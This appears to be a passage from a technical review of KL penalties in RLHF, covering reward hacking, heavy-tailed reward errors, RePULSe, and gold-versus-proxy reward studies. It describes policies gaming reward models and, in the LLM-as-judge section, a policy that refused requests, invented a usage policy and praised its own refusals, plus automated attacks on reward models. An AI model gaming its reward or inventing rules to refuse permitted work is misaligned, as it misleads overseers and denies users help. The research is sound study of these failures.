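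The same factor delays rare outputs that the reward favours. Without a penalty and with s = +1, an output that starts at 1% takes about 108 units to reach half of all outputs, and one that starts at one in a million takes about a million. The steady-state share can be close to 100% in both cases. Stopping a run early can therefore partly substitute for the penalty in limiting rare hacks.

These times don't predict how many steps a real run needs. Because responses share parameters, training against one bad response can also suppress similar ones, and Adam's rescaled steps partly change the effect of small gradients. The simple model does show that training can be slow to reduce a rare output even when the penalty isn't preventing the reduction.

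### Outputs the policy never draws

The equations above describe the average update, but a run draws only a finite number of samples. When 1% of responses are undesired, a group of eight has a 92% chance of containing none. If all eight responses earn the same reward, subtracting the group's average leaves zero for each, so the reward contributes no update for that prompt. At the steady-state share in the example, a run would have a 63% chance of drawing a million responses without an undesired one.

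Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, explain that the probability of a bad output can still fall indirectly when the policy does not sample it, either because other outputs gain probability and the total must stay at 1, or because training against similar outputs generalises to it. They argue that this matters for deployed models, since a failure with a one-in-a-million chance would occur about a thousand times in a billion queries.

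Multiplicative updates also give training no direct information about a rare bad output until it is sampled. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) applies such an update to a neural network's logits. It removes the action's own probability from the average step, so the logits of rare outputs change faster on average. But estimating that step from samples requires dividing by the probability of the sampled action, which multiplies the step by a million for an output drawn once in a million times. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this division cancels in the ordinary policy gradient, so the multiplicative update has higher variance.

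### When the penalty becomes a bonus

The penalty on a single sampled response, β ln(policy probability / reference probability), is negative when the policy is less likely than the reference to produce that response, so subtracting the penalty increases the reward.

Suppose training has reduced an undesired response's probability from 1% under the reference policy to 0.01%. The log of the ratio is −4.6, so at β = 0.1 the response receives a bonus of 0.46 points each time the policy samples it. If the reward function deducts one point for the response, the net deduction is only about 0.54. Once the response is about 22,000 times rarer than under the reference, the bonus reaches one point and cancels the deduction, so the response is at its steady-state probability. If it becomes rarer still, the bonus exceeds the deduction and pushes its probability back up.

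Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, argue that this weakness contributes to reward hacking. A good policy rarely gives a low-quality answer, but when it does, the KL penalty on that sample may be weak or negative. They think the problem is worse if the reward model also overrates the answer. Their argument holds for answers that the policy gives less often than the reference does. But if training has made a rare answer more common, its penalty is positive, however small its probability, so the argument does not cover a hack that is already becoming more common.

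Zhai and colleagues add a second penalty based on how much several reward models disagree about an answer, regardless of how the answer's probability has changed. They also replace the KL term with the squared log ratio, which is never negative. This changes the size of the term but not its direction, because reducing the squared ratio still raises the probability of any answer that is rarer than it was under the reference policy.

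GRPO's non-negative estimator, y − 1 − ln y, has an even stronger effect of this kind. Here y is the reference policy's probability for an answer divided by the current policy's, so it is 100 for an answer that has become 100 times rarer. The estimator's gradient pushes that answer's log probability up with strength β(y − 1), or 99β, compared with 4.6β for the usual log ratio. Averaged over samples from the current policy, these pushes follow the gradient of forward KL, not reverse KL. Ignoring GRPO's reward rescaling, training at β = 0.1 would therefore settle at 0.091% undesired outputs, the forward-KL share from the earlier comparison, instead of 0.00005%.

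### RePULSe: a second model that looks for bad outputs

Zhao and colleagues developed a method called RePULSe to keep finding bad outputs after the main policy has almost stopped giving them. It trains a second language model, the proposal, alongside the policy. The proposal learns to sample from a target distribution that gives each response a probability proportional to

policy probability × exp(−k × reward)

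The target distribution has the same form as the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, with the sign of the reward reversed and the current policy as the reference. The best results usually came with k between 5 and 30. At k = 10, a response that has a one-in-a-million probability under the current policy and scores a point lower than the rest makes up about 2% of the target distribution, so the proposal can produce it regularly.

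Each training step has three parts:

1. The proposal generates responses and learns to match the target distribution more closely. Zhao and colleagues train it with forward KL, because they want it to cover many kinds of bad output instead of settling on one.
2. The method gives each of these responses a weight, to correct for differences between the proposal and the target, and lowers the policy's probability of producing it.
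3. The policy generates its own responses and learns from their rewards as usual.

A coefficient α controls the strength of the second part. Values between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best. Higher values damaged average performance too much, and lower ones did less to reduce bad outputs.

Zhao and colleagues also tried simpler ways to focus on bad outputs. One baseline changed the reward to punish low-scoring responses exponentially more, and another used the policy as the proposal. In both, training can still act only on bad outputs that the policy samples.

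### The two-token experiment

Zhao and colleagues made their first test small enough that they could calculate the probability of a bad output exactly. DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, and a bad output was any completion containing a token from a short list, mostly swear words. They calculated the probability that the first token was on the list, then added the probability of getting each of the roughly 50,000 other first tokens followed by a listed one.

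The main version had no KL penalty. The standard methods, PPO and REINFORCE (a simpler policy-gradient method), quickly reduced the probability of bad outputs at first but made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and finished much lower, with nearly the same average reward. This is good evidence for the sampling explanation, since no penalty was raising the probability of bad outputs. PPO made only one pass over each batch here, so its result doesn't show how PPO with several passes would behave.

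The unpenalised policy also stopped producing useful text; a typical completion was "member member". When Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty, coefficients of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty. At a coefficient of 10, the completions were more varied and included "world leader" and "college professor". RePULSe still reached lower probabilities of bad outputs than the changed-reward baseline at a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty).

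### The larger experiments

Two more tests used instruction-following models and 20,000 training prompts, which mixed ordinary requests with attempts to elicit harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues could not calculate exact probabilities in these tests, so they counted a response as bad if its reward fell below a threshold. They read samples to choose each threshold so that most responses below it were clearly bad.

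| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Maximum response length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL coefficient | 0.2 | 2 |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Bad output | Reward below −5 | Reward below −7 |
| Test responses per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe takes about twice as much computation per policy update. For a fair comparison, every method got the same number of samples, so the baselines made twice as many policy updates. The experiments compared average return with the share of bad outputs across many settings. For the smaller model, RePULSe gave a better trade-off than the baselines where bad outputs were rarest. For the larger model, it also improved on the best trade-offs the baselines reached. Its advantage grew when all methods made the same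 number of policy updates.

The RePULSe evaluation also included an automated search for text that elicits a bad answer when added to a prompt. An attack succeeded if any of 1,000 responses to the modified prompt fell below the reward threshold. RePULSe seemed to reduce the success rate, but the test used only ten prompts per model, so it is weak evidence of general robustness.

Because the threshold uses the same reward model as training, the experiments measure how well RePULSe removes outputs that the reward model already scores low. They can't show whether it removes faults that earn high scores, such as convincing invented citations. A test on 10,000 responses is also too small to measure a failure rate of one in a million.

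### The trade-off that the penalty forces

Zhao and colleagues point out that any non-zero KL penalty forces a trade-off between average return and the probability of bad outputs. If the reference sometimes gives bad outputs, the policy with the highest return does too. Any policy that gives fewer bad outputs than this optimum must have a lower return, or it would itself be the optimum.

Removing undesired outputs from the optimal policy can reduce return very little. A policy's return falls short of the maximum by β KL(policy || optimum), so if the undesired class is removed and the proportions among other outputs stay the same, the loss is −β ln(1 − p*), or roughly βp*. In the earlier example, this is about 0.004 points at β = 1, where p* is 0.37%, and 0.00000005 points at β = 0.1. Any larger loss in an experiment probably comes from training that also changes the proportions among good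 outputs. Before a run reaches the optimum, return can rise while bad outputs become rarer, so there need not be a trade-off.

RePULSe's results depend on how close the runs were to convergence. Zhao and colleagues chose high KL coefficients so that training could get fairly close to convergence with limited computing power. They judged the baselines nearly converged because doubling the passes over the prompts from two to four brought only modest improvement. But the p(1 − p) factor also makes progress slow far from the steady state. In the smaller model's setting, a bad response that scores 5 points below the alternatives has s/β = −25, so its steady-state odds are about 70 billion times lower than under the reference. On prompts with a gap that large, any bad responses still common enough to count would mostly reflect unfinished training.

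At lower KL coefficients, convergence took longer and the result changed. After two passes, RePULSe could still beat baselines given two passes, but it was far behind baselines given four. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to win if all methods train for long enough, but they lacked the computing power to test this. A developer with a fixed budget and a low KL coefficient may do better with ordinary updates.

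It is also unclear whether the method would work at larger scale, because the models tested were small and their responses short. Longer responses allow far more kinds of bad output, which makes them harder to cover. The proposal also starts as a copy of a language model and learns from its own samples. If the original model almost never gives bad outputs, the proposal may sample too few to learn from, so the method could struggle most with the rare failures it was designed to remove.

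## Rewards with extreme errors

The steady-state formula depends on the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's outputs. If extremely high rewards are not rare enough, this average is infinite at every β and no policy maximises the objective. *Catastrophic Goodhart* models the training reward as a response's true quality plus an error, and examines whether a KL penalty still leads to good responses when the errors can be extreme.

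### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability of a value above x when x is large. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

exp(tx) × P(reward > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

and light otherwise. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while power laws and lognormal distributions have heavy ones. An exponential distribution with a mean of 1 exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 draws and 100 about once in 10⁴³. A power law with P(reward > x) = 1/x³ exceeds 10 once in a thousand draws and 100 once in a million.

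### Large gains at almost no divergence

The first theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that under a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can raise its average reward by any amount at an arbitrarily small KL. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the share of outputs with rewards above t to c/t, where c is a constant. Each of these outputs earns more than t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL is roughly

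(c/t) × ln((c/t) / reference's share above t)

When the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks towards zero as t increases. The table shows this for the 1/x³ power law with c = 10.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL (nats) | Gain in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00029 | 15 |

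A larger c gives a larger gain, and a higher threshold again makes the KL negligible. With the exponential distribution, the same change gains about 10 points and adds nearly 10 nats of KL at every threshold.

The result also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished response. The policy can multiply each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, which adds no divergence among responses with equal rewards.

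A second theorem shows that if true quality has a light tail, a small KL allows only a small change in its average. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average can rise by at most σ√(2 × KL). At 0.00029 nats this is 0.024σ, while the average reward has risen by 15 points. The paper uses the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for the outcome in which reward grows without limit but quality ends up no better than the reference's. Neither theorem assumes that errors are independent of quality.

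### The cost of a rare hack

A hack here is a response with a large reward error. Suppose the reference policy gives a particular hack with probability q, and a new policy gives it with probability α but otherwise matches the reference. If α is small but much larger than q, the KL is about α ln(α/q). Subtracting α gives a closer estimate, because every other response becomes slightly less likely. For α = 0.001 and q of one in a million, the KL is 0.0069 − 0.001, or 0.0059 nats.

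The hack raises the average reward by α times its reward advantage, so this policy beats the reference once the advantage exceeds 5.9β, or 0.30 points at β = 0.05. At an advantage of 6.9β, the optimal share under the two-class formula is 0.1%.

If the hack scores 1,000 points more than other responses, producing it 0.1% of the time raises the average reward by a full point. At β = 0.05 the penalty is only 0.0003 points. All of the measured gain comes from the hack, and the other 99.9% of responses are no better than before, so a tiny undesired share doesn't show that the rise in reward is real. Someone who reads 100 responses has a 90% chance of seeing no hack. Comparing the average reward with the median would reveal the problem, because the median would barely change.

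This policy is better than the reference but is not the optimum at a fixed β. With an advantage of 1,000 points, the two-class formula gives the hack a steady-state share of almost 100%. The hack stays rare only if something else limits the policy, such as a cap on the KL or stopping training early.

With a truly heavy tail, there is no steady-state share. The objective can rise without limit whether hacks become ever rarer, as in the table, or come to make up most outputs. In the power-law example, a policy that gives only outputs with rewards above 1,000 has a KL of 20.7 nats and an average reward of 1,500. *Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges that the rare-hack policies are only one family of policies that score highly. It says that under a fixed penalty, reward and KL would more likely grow together, and quality might grow too.

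The paper considers the bad outcome more likely in two other setups. The first caps the KL or adjusts β to reach a target KL, as Ziegler and colleagues did. One nat of KL can raise normally distributed quality by at most 1.4 standard deviations. In the power-law example, using that nat to make outputs with rewards above a million more likely raises the average reward by about 40,000 points, so the best policy uses the allowed KL on hacks. The second setup passes the average reward through a bounded function before subtracting the penalty. Once rare hacks push that function close to its maximum, the policy can gain more by moving back towards the reference, which undoes improvements in quality.

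A model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so its reward has a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The paper calls a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it over its range. In that case an optimum exists at every β, but if the maximum reward is very high, such as a billion points, the optimum can still consist almost entirely of hacks.

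### Light-tailed, independent errors

The result reverses if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The weight exp(r/β) then splits into exp(quality/β) × exp(error/β), and because of the independence, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of quality. The optimal policy therefore improves quality as much as it would with a perfect reward. If quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as β falls.

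This conclusion follows directly from the factorisation, whereas the last step of the proof in *Catastrophic Goodhart* appears to assume it. The factorisation argument needs somewhat lighter tails than the paper's definition requires, because the average of exp(r/β) must be finite. If r follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, that average is infinite when β is 1 or less.

Tails also matter when the paper models optimisation as conditioning, which means sampling from the reference and keeping only outputs with rewards above a threshold. If errors are independent of quality and their tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of quality, average quality returns to the reference's level as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high reward then almost always comes from one extreme error, which is unrelated to quality. If the tail of the errors instead falls faster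 than any exponential and quality is unbounded, average quality rises without limit.

A simulation of best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, gave similar results. N ran from 1 to 65,536, and in most settings the standard deviation of quality was twice that of the errors. With normal errors, quality kept rising with N. In five of six settings with lognormal or Student's t errors, both heavy-tailed, quality rose at first and began to fall when N reached around 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, it peaked only near the largest N. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tails are heavy enough to make its variance infinite, quality never rose much above its starting level.

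In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) separately proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

### When errors depend on quality

Real reward errors probably depend on quality. For instance, a reward model that overrates confident writing makes its largest errors on confident wrong answers.

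*Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet conditioning on higher and higher reward eventually stops improving quality. Quality is standard normal. Errors have a variance of 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and are zero otherwise. The highest rewards therefore come from mediocre outputs with large errors. The paper states that average quality tends to 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, because outputs with quality near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach the same reward.

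Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption for jointly normal quality and error. If a is the variance of quality, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, average quality among outputs with rewards above m approaches

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

They assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees a positive result. Without that assumption, quality can fall. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of selected reward lowers quality by 0.25 points. The KL-penalised optimum changes average quality by (a + c)/β, which has the same sign, so in this case lowering β steadily reduces quality even though every tail is light.

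Dependence between error and quality can also make heavy tails more harmful. In another example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the largest errors tend to fall on the worst outputs, so selecting for reward drives quality down to its minimum instead of back to the reference policy's average.

This makes light tails less reassuring. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that dependence explains why researchers have seen quality fall when they heavily optimise reward models that look light-tailed.

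### Tails of real reward models

The paper scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. It also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy than random text.

The Pythia model's scores for random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's for Llama's text. Starling's scores for random text were harder to interpret, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Overall, the evidence favours light tails. However, a sample of 16,000 provides little information about responses rarer than one in 16,000, and a light-tailed reward doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed, though it suggests they are.

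To look further into the tail, the paper used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, an automated search that swaps tokens to raise the score. The best sequence scored 2.24 on Starling, but its log probability under Llama was −1339.70. A policy that gave it 1% of the time would have a KL of

0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats

and would gain only about 0.026 points of average reward. The printed formula has a minus sign before 1339.70, which would make the KL negative. The total of 13.35 requires a plus. The printed sum for the reward also needs a plus, 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329), to give 0.0257.

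This is a very small gain in reward for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could always give a response from the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own. At β = 0.05, the sequence would need a reward advantage of about 67 points to become as common as ordinary responses, but its advantage is about 2.6. Below β of about 0.0019, however, the two-class formula would favour this sequence over Llama's average response, and some published runs use 0.001. In practice, a run would never sample something so improbable, and ordinary text with higher scores would probably become dominant first. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

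### Evidence from newer reward models

Few tests cover newer models, and none fits a tail to the rewards of responses from a realistic reference policy. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question about "the greatest thing ever". All ten score distributions had positive skewness, between 0.07 and 1.76. This does not show that they are heavy-tailed, since an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed, has a skewness of 2.

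For one of the ten, a 2-billion-parameter model, the highest token score was 4.6, about seven standard deviations above the model's mean. In a sample that large, a normal distribution would reach only about 4.5 standard deviations and an exponential one about 11. Searches over longer answers found a best score of 9.4 with three tokens and 9.7 with more. These scores are high for the model but far below the values that the theorem needs. The exhaustive test also counts every token equally, while a reference policy assigns most of them almost no probability.

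Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to attack Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The policy fed it raw token IDs that need not form readable text. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's. The attacked model's score kept rising, while a second reward model's score rose and then fell.

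This is the closest thing to evidence of extreme rewards in a current model, but it does not meet the theorem's condition. A tail can be heavier than a normal distribution's and still be light. The theorem also concerns rewards under the reference policy, not under a policy that has already learned to exploit them.

### Training with artificial heavy tails

Two experiments added extreme errors on purpose. *Catastrophic Goodhart* trained Pythia 1B with PPO. The reward was a reward model's score, which represented true quality, plus a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often "the" appeared. The training program adjusted β to move the KL towards a target of 0.5. Midway through, the responses were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later they consisted largely of that word, and the training reward passed a billion. The hack was obvious by then, unlike the rare hacks in the theorem.

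Zhang and colleagues raised a learned reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign, which preserves the order of responses. At a power of 8, a score of 3 becomes 6,561 and a score of 1 stays the same. With GRPO and a KL penalty at β = 1, the training reward generally kept rising as the policy drifted, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. These runs show that a KL penalty can fail when rewards are extreme, but they don't show how often real rewards are extreme.

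### Bounding the reward or changing the penalty

The simplest remedy is to give the reward an upper and lower limit. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a hack used 0.1% of the time can add at most 0.002 points to the average, so rare hacks cannot raise the average much. The limits also ensure that an optimum exists at every positive β. Hacks can still become common, however, because at a low β even a modest reward advantage can turn a behavior that is rare under the reference policy into the majority of outputs.

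Limiting the reward can also distort the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit, which is itself heavy-tailed. If training clips the reward, all losses beyond the limit count the same. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers commonly clip score changes to between −1 and 1. A learned reward model's extreme scores probably mean little, so limiting them seems unlikely to discard much useful information.

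Another option is a penalty that grows faster for rare outputs. Zhang and colleagues use Rényi divergence, a family that approaches reverse KL as its order approaches 1. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + chi-squared). The hack's rise from one in a million to 0.1% produces a KL of 0.0059 nats but an order-2 Rényi divergence of about 0.69, more than a hundred times as much. Zhang and colleagues prove that capping this divergence limits the gain in average reward for a broad class of heavy tails.

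The proof limits false gains but does not guarantee better quality, and it applies to a cap on the divergence rather than a fixed penalty. If the reference policy's reward exceeds x with probability exp(−√x), a policy that produces only outputs with reward above x has a Rényi divergence of √x from the reference at every order. Its average reward is above x, so reward minus β times the divergence grows without limit as x increases.

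Their experiments did use a fixed penalty, and Rényi orders above 1 kept the gold reward much more stable than KL did, both with the artificial tails and in the attack on Skywork-Reward-V2. Part of that advantage may come from a stronger overall penalty, because Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases and every run used the same β of 1. Separating the effect of the order from that of penalty strength would require KL runs with larger values of β.

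## Learned reward models: what happens when beta is varied

The most direct way to measure the effect of β is to train the same policy against the same reward model at several values of β, then score the results with a better measure of quality. Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every checkpoint, so most of these studies use a stronger model as the gold reward.

### Gold and proxy rewards

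Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the experimental setup that later studies followed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N sampling, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

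In one example of the problem from the best-of-N runs, the policy wrote N answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model picked the answer it scored highest.

| N | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled paragraph about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
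| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Results for single questions are erratic, but the average gold score over many questions rose smoothly and then fell. For PPO, Gao and colleagues fitted it with

gold score = d(a − b ln d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and the reference policy scores zero. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when the KL is 20 nats and returns to zero at 148 nats.

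Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study gave no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

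The gold score can fall even without the extreme rewards described in the previous section. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy moves away from the responses the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues set β to zero in all but one of their PPO experiments. In that one, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size at several values of β. With a larger β, the KL levelled off sooner, but the gold score at any given KL was the same. They concluded that the penalty's effect on the gold score resembled that of stopping an unpenalised run early. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to other training settings. PPO's limit on the size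 of each update also slows the growth of KL, even when β is zero.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL. This fits the theory, because the penalised optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL. But gold reward did not measurably increase, so the gap between the two scores widened.

For average quality, choosing β was much like choosing when to stop training, and a developer needs some measure of true quality to do either well. The result is less informative about the share of undesired outputs, because the average gain is the same whether every response gains 1 point or 90% of responses gain 1.5 points and 10% lose 3.5.

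Early stopping and a penalty can also leave the policy with different faults. Suppose each of two prompts has a hack that earns one extra point of reward. One hack starts with a probability of 1% and the other with a probability of one in a million. The next table compares an unpenalised run, stopped when the first hack reaches 99%, with the penalised optimum that has the same total KL (β is about 0.114). The calculation uses the ordinary gradient, with separate parameters for each prompt.

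| | Hack that starts at 1% | Hack that starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised run, stopped early | 99% | 0.0001% |
| Penalised optimum | 98.5% | 0.63% |

The average rewards differ by less than 0.001 points, but the rare hack is about 6,300 times more common at the penalised optimum. A real penalised run would probably stop well short of that, because training changes rare outputs slowly. So a levelled-off KL is only weak evidence that the share of every rare fault has settled.

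### Longer answers and reward clipping

*ODIN* (2024) examines a common form of reward hacking, in which RLHF makes answers longer without making them better. The researchers trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler policy-gradient method, across a large grid of settings. A language model then compared each policy's answers with those of the SFT model, which gave a win score:

win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons

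A policy that wins 50% of its comparisons, loses 30% and ties 20% has a win score of 70. Because such judges tend to favour long answers, the study compared win scores at equal average length.

With a larger β, answers grew less, but the win score was also lower, because the policy stayed closer to the SFT model. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' curve, since a penalty that keeps the policy short of the peak prevents real improvement as well as reward hacking.

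The penalty mattered much less once the researchers added reward clipping, which caps the score in both directions. The steady-state formula suggests why. Suppose ordinary answers score 0 and a hack that starts with a 1% share scores 3. At β = 0.2, s/β is 15 and the hack's steady-state share is 99.997%. Clipping rewards at 1 reduces s/β to 5 and the share to 60%. Raising β to 0.6 would also hold this hack to 60%, but it would weaken training on every smaller difference in reward.

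In the ReMax runs, however, clipping rewards at 1 hindered learning, and finding a good threshold took careful tuning. Without reward clipping, tightening PPO's limit on the size of each update raised the best win scores by about 2.5 points.

The paper's own method instead trains the reward model to produce two scores that together predict human preferences, one correlated with length and the other as uncorrelated with it as possible. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second score. In the formula, this reduces the reward gap s for padded answers, so their share should fall at every β. The resulting policies had higher win scores at a given length than policies trained with clipping and an explicit length penalty, even though the researchers searched more settings for the latter.

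### Language models as judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with newer models. Their gold judge, the large open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores, then used them as judges while training policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

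In a test of the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B was trained against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scores without reasoning first, with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five settings led to similar reward hacking, with a poor gold score by the end of training. The judge had looked reliable beforehand, with an agreement of 87.8 with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect.

This result doesn't rule out that a larger β would have worked, because all five values are probably weak for GRPO. If a group contains only two reward levels, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the gap between them at least 2, however small it was before. At β = 0.1, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds of a hack by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Noise in the judge's scores would reduce the normalised gap, but it would have to reduce it a great deal before β = 0.1 became a strong restraint.

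The hack would also spread at a similar speed across these settings. With a fixed one-point advantage and the ordinary gradient, a hack that starts at 1% of outputs takes only about 14% longer to reach half of them at β = 0.1 than at β = 0. A sweep well beyond 0.1 could show whether a stronger penalty prevents the hacking and how much useful learning it also prevents.

Liu and colleagues' other experiments cast doubt on the gold score itself. Some judges learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning before giving a score, and the policies trained with them kept improving on the gold score. When the researchers read about 100 responses from one such policy, they found that it consistently refused the request, invented a usage policy that banned such requests, and added a note praising the refusal. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as the judge,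 this policy scored 89.6%, ahead of much stronger models.

That run was a success by the gold score, but nearly all its responses were undesired by any ordinary definition. Every study that relies on a gold model has some version of this problem. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out errors in the gold labels, such as a preference for answers that only appear to do what the user asked.

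### The best reward at each KL

The studies above compare trained policies with one another. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, compare them with the highest average reward that any policy could earn at the same KL. They start from the formula for the optimal policy, which gives

ln(π*(y)/ref(y)) = r(y)/β − ln Z

Averaging both sides over the optimal policy's outputs gives the reverse KL on the left. Averaging over the reference's outputs gives the forward KL with a minus sign. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes ln Z and leaves

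gain in average reward = β × (reverse KL + forward KL)

In the two-class example with p0 = 1%, s = +1 and β = 0.5, the reverse KL is 0.077 nats and the forward KL is 0.042. Half their sum is 0.059, which equals the rise in average reward as the share goes from 1% to 6.9%.

If rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution, the formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduces exactly to the earlier rule that reward grows with the square root of KL, so their claim to have disproved that rule is too strong. Their formula also covers other distributions.

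The second theorem expresses the optimal policy's average on any measure of quality as a weighted average over samples from the reference, where each sample has weight exp(r/β). If the measure is 1 for undesired responses and 0 for the rest, this average is the steady-state share p*. A developer could therefore label a batch of reference responses, score them with the reward model and estimate p* at several values of β before any training.

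In their experiments, estimates of the reward gain typically settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though they took longer at small β. Measuring rare faults would take many more samples. In the earlier example of invented citations, convincing fakes make up one response in 10,000, so a batch of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the estimated share at β = 0.05 would be practically zero instead of 69%.

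The researchers estimated the best possible reward at each KL on two tasks. They used a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model to answer prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. Best-of-N sampling, with N up to 10,000, came close to the estimated limit at every KL. PPO and GRPO fell well short of it, even in the best run from an extensive search of settings.

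The result for PPO and GRPO is more convincing than the one for best-of-N. An estimate of the limit from 10,000 samples can't include a reward higher than the best of them or a KL above ln 10,000 (9.2 nats). At the high end, the estimated limit and best-of-N both depend on the top few samples from the same model, so they would tend to agree. But PPO and GRPO fell short of the estimated limit, even though an estimate that was too low would make them look closer to the true limit than they are.

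Real training therefore uses much of its KL on changes that earn little reward. Gao and colleagues also found that PPO needed far more KL than best-of-N to raise the gold score, and far more before the score fell. When they compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the gold scores were much closer, and PPO's peaked higher. So a KL value that is safe for one method could be too high or needlessly low for another.

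### When a smaller β means more hacking

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also argue that a smaller β leads to more reward hacking. They compare the optimal policies for the proxy and gold rewards at the same β. Their formula for the loss in gold reward contains exp(error/β), where the error is the proxy reward minus the gold reward, so they conclude that the effect of errors grows exponentially as β falls. This result is derived for optimal policies rather than measured in trained models.

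The conclusion holds for some proxy errors but not for others. The next table shows the steady-state share of undesired outputs when they start at 10% and their gold reward is 1 point lower than that of desired outputs. One proxy scores them half a point lower than desired outputs, and the other scores them half a point higher.

| β | Trained on the gold reward | Proxy deducts 0.5 | Proxy pays 0.5 |
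|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 6.3% | 15.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 3.9% | 23.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 0.075% | 94.3% |

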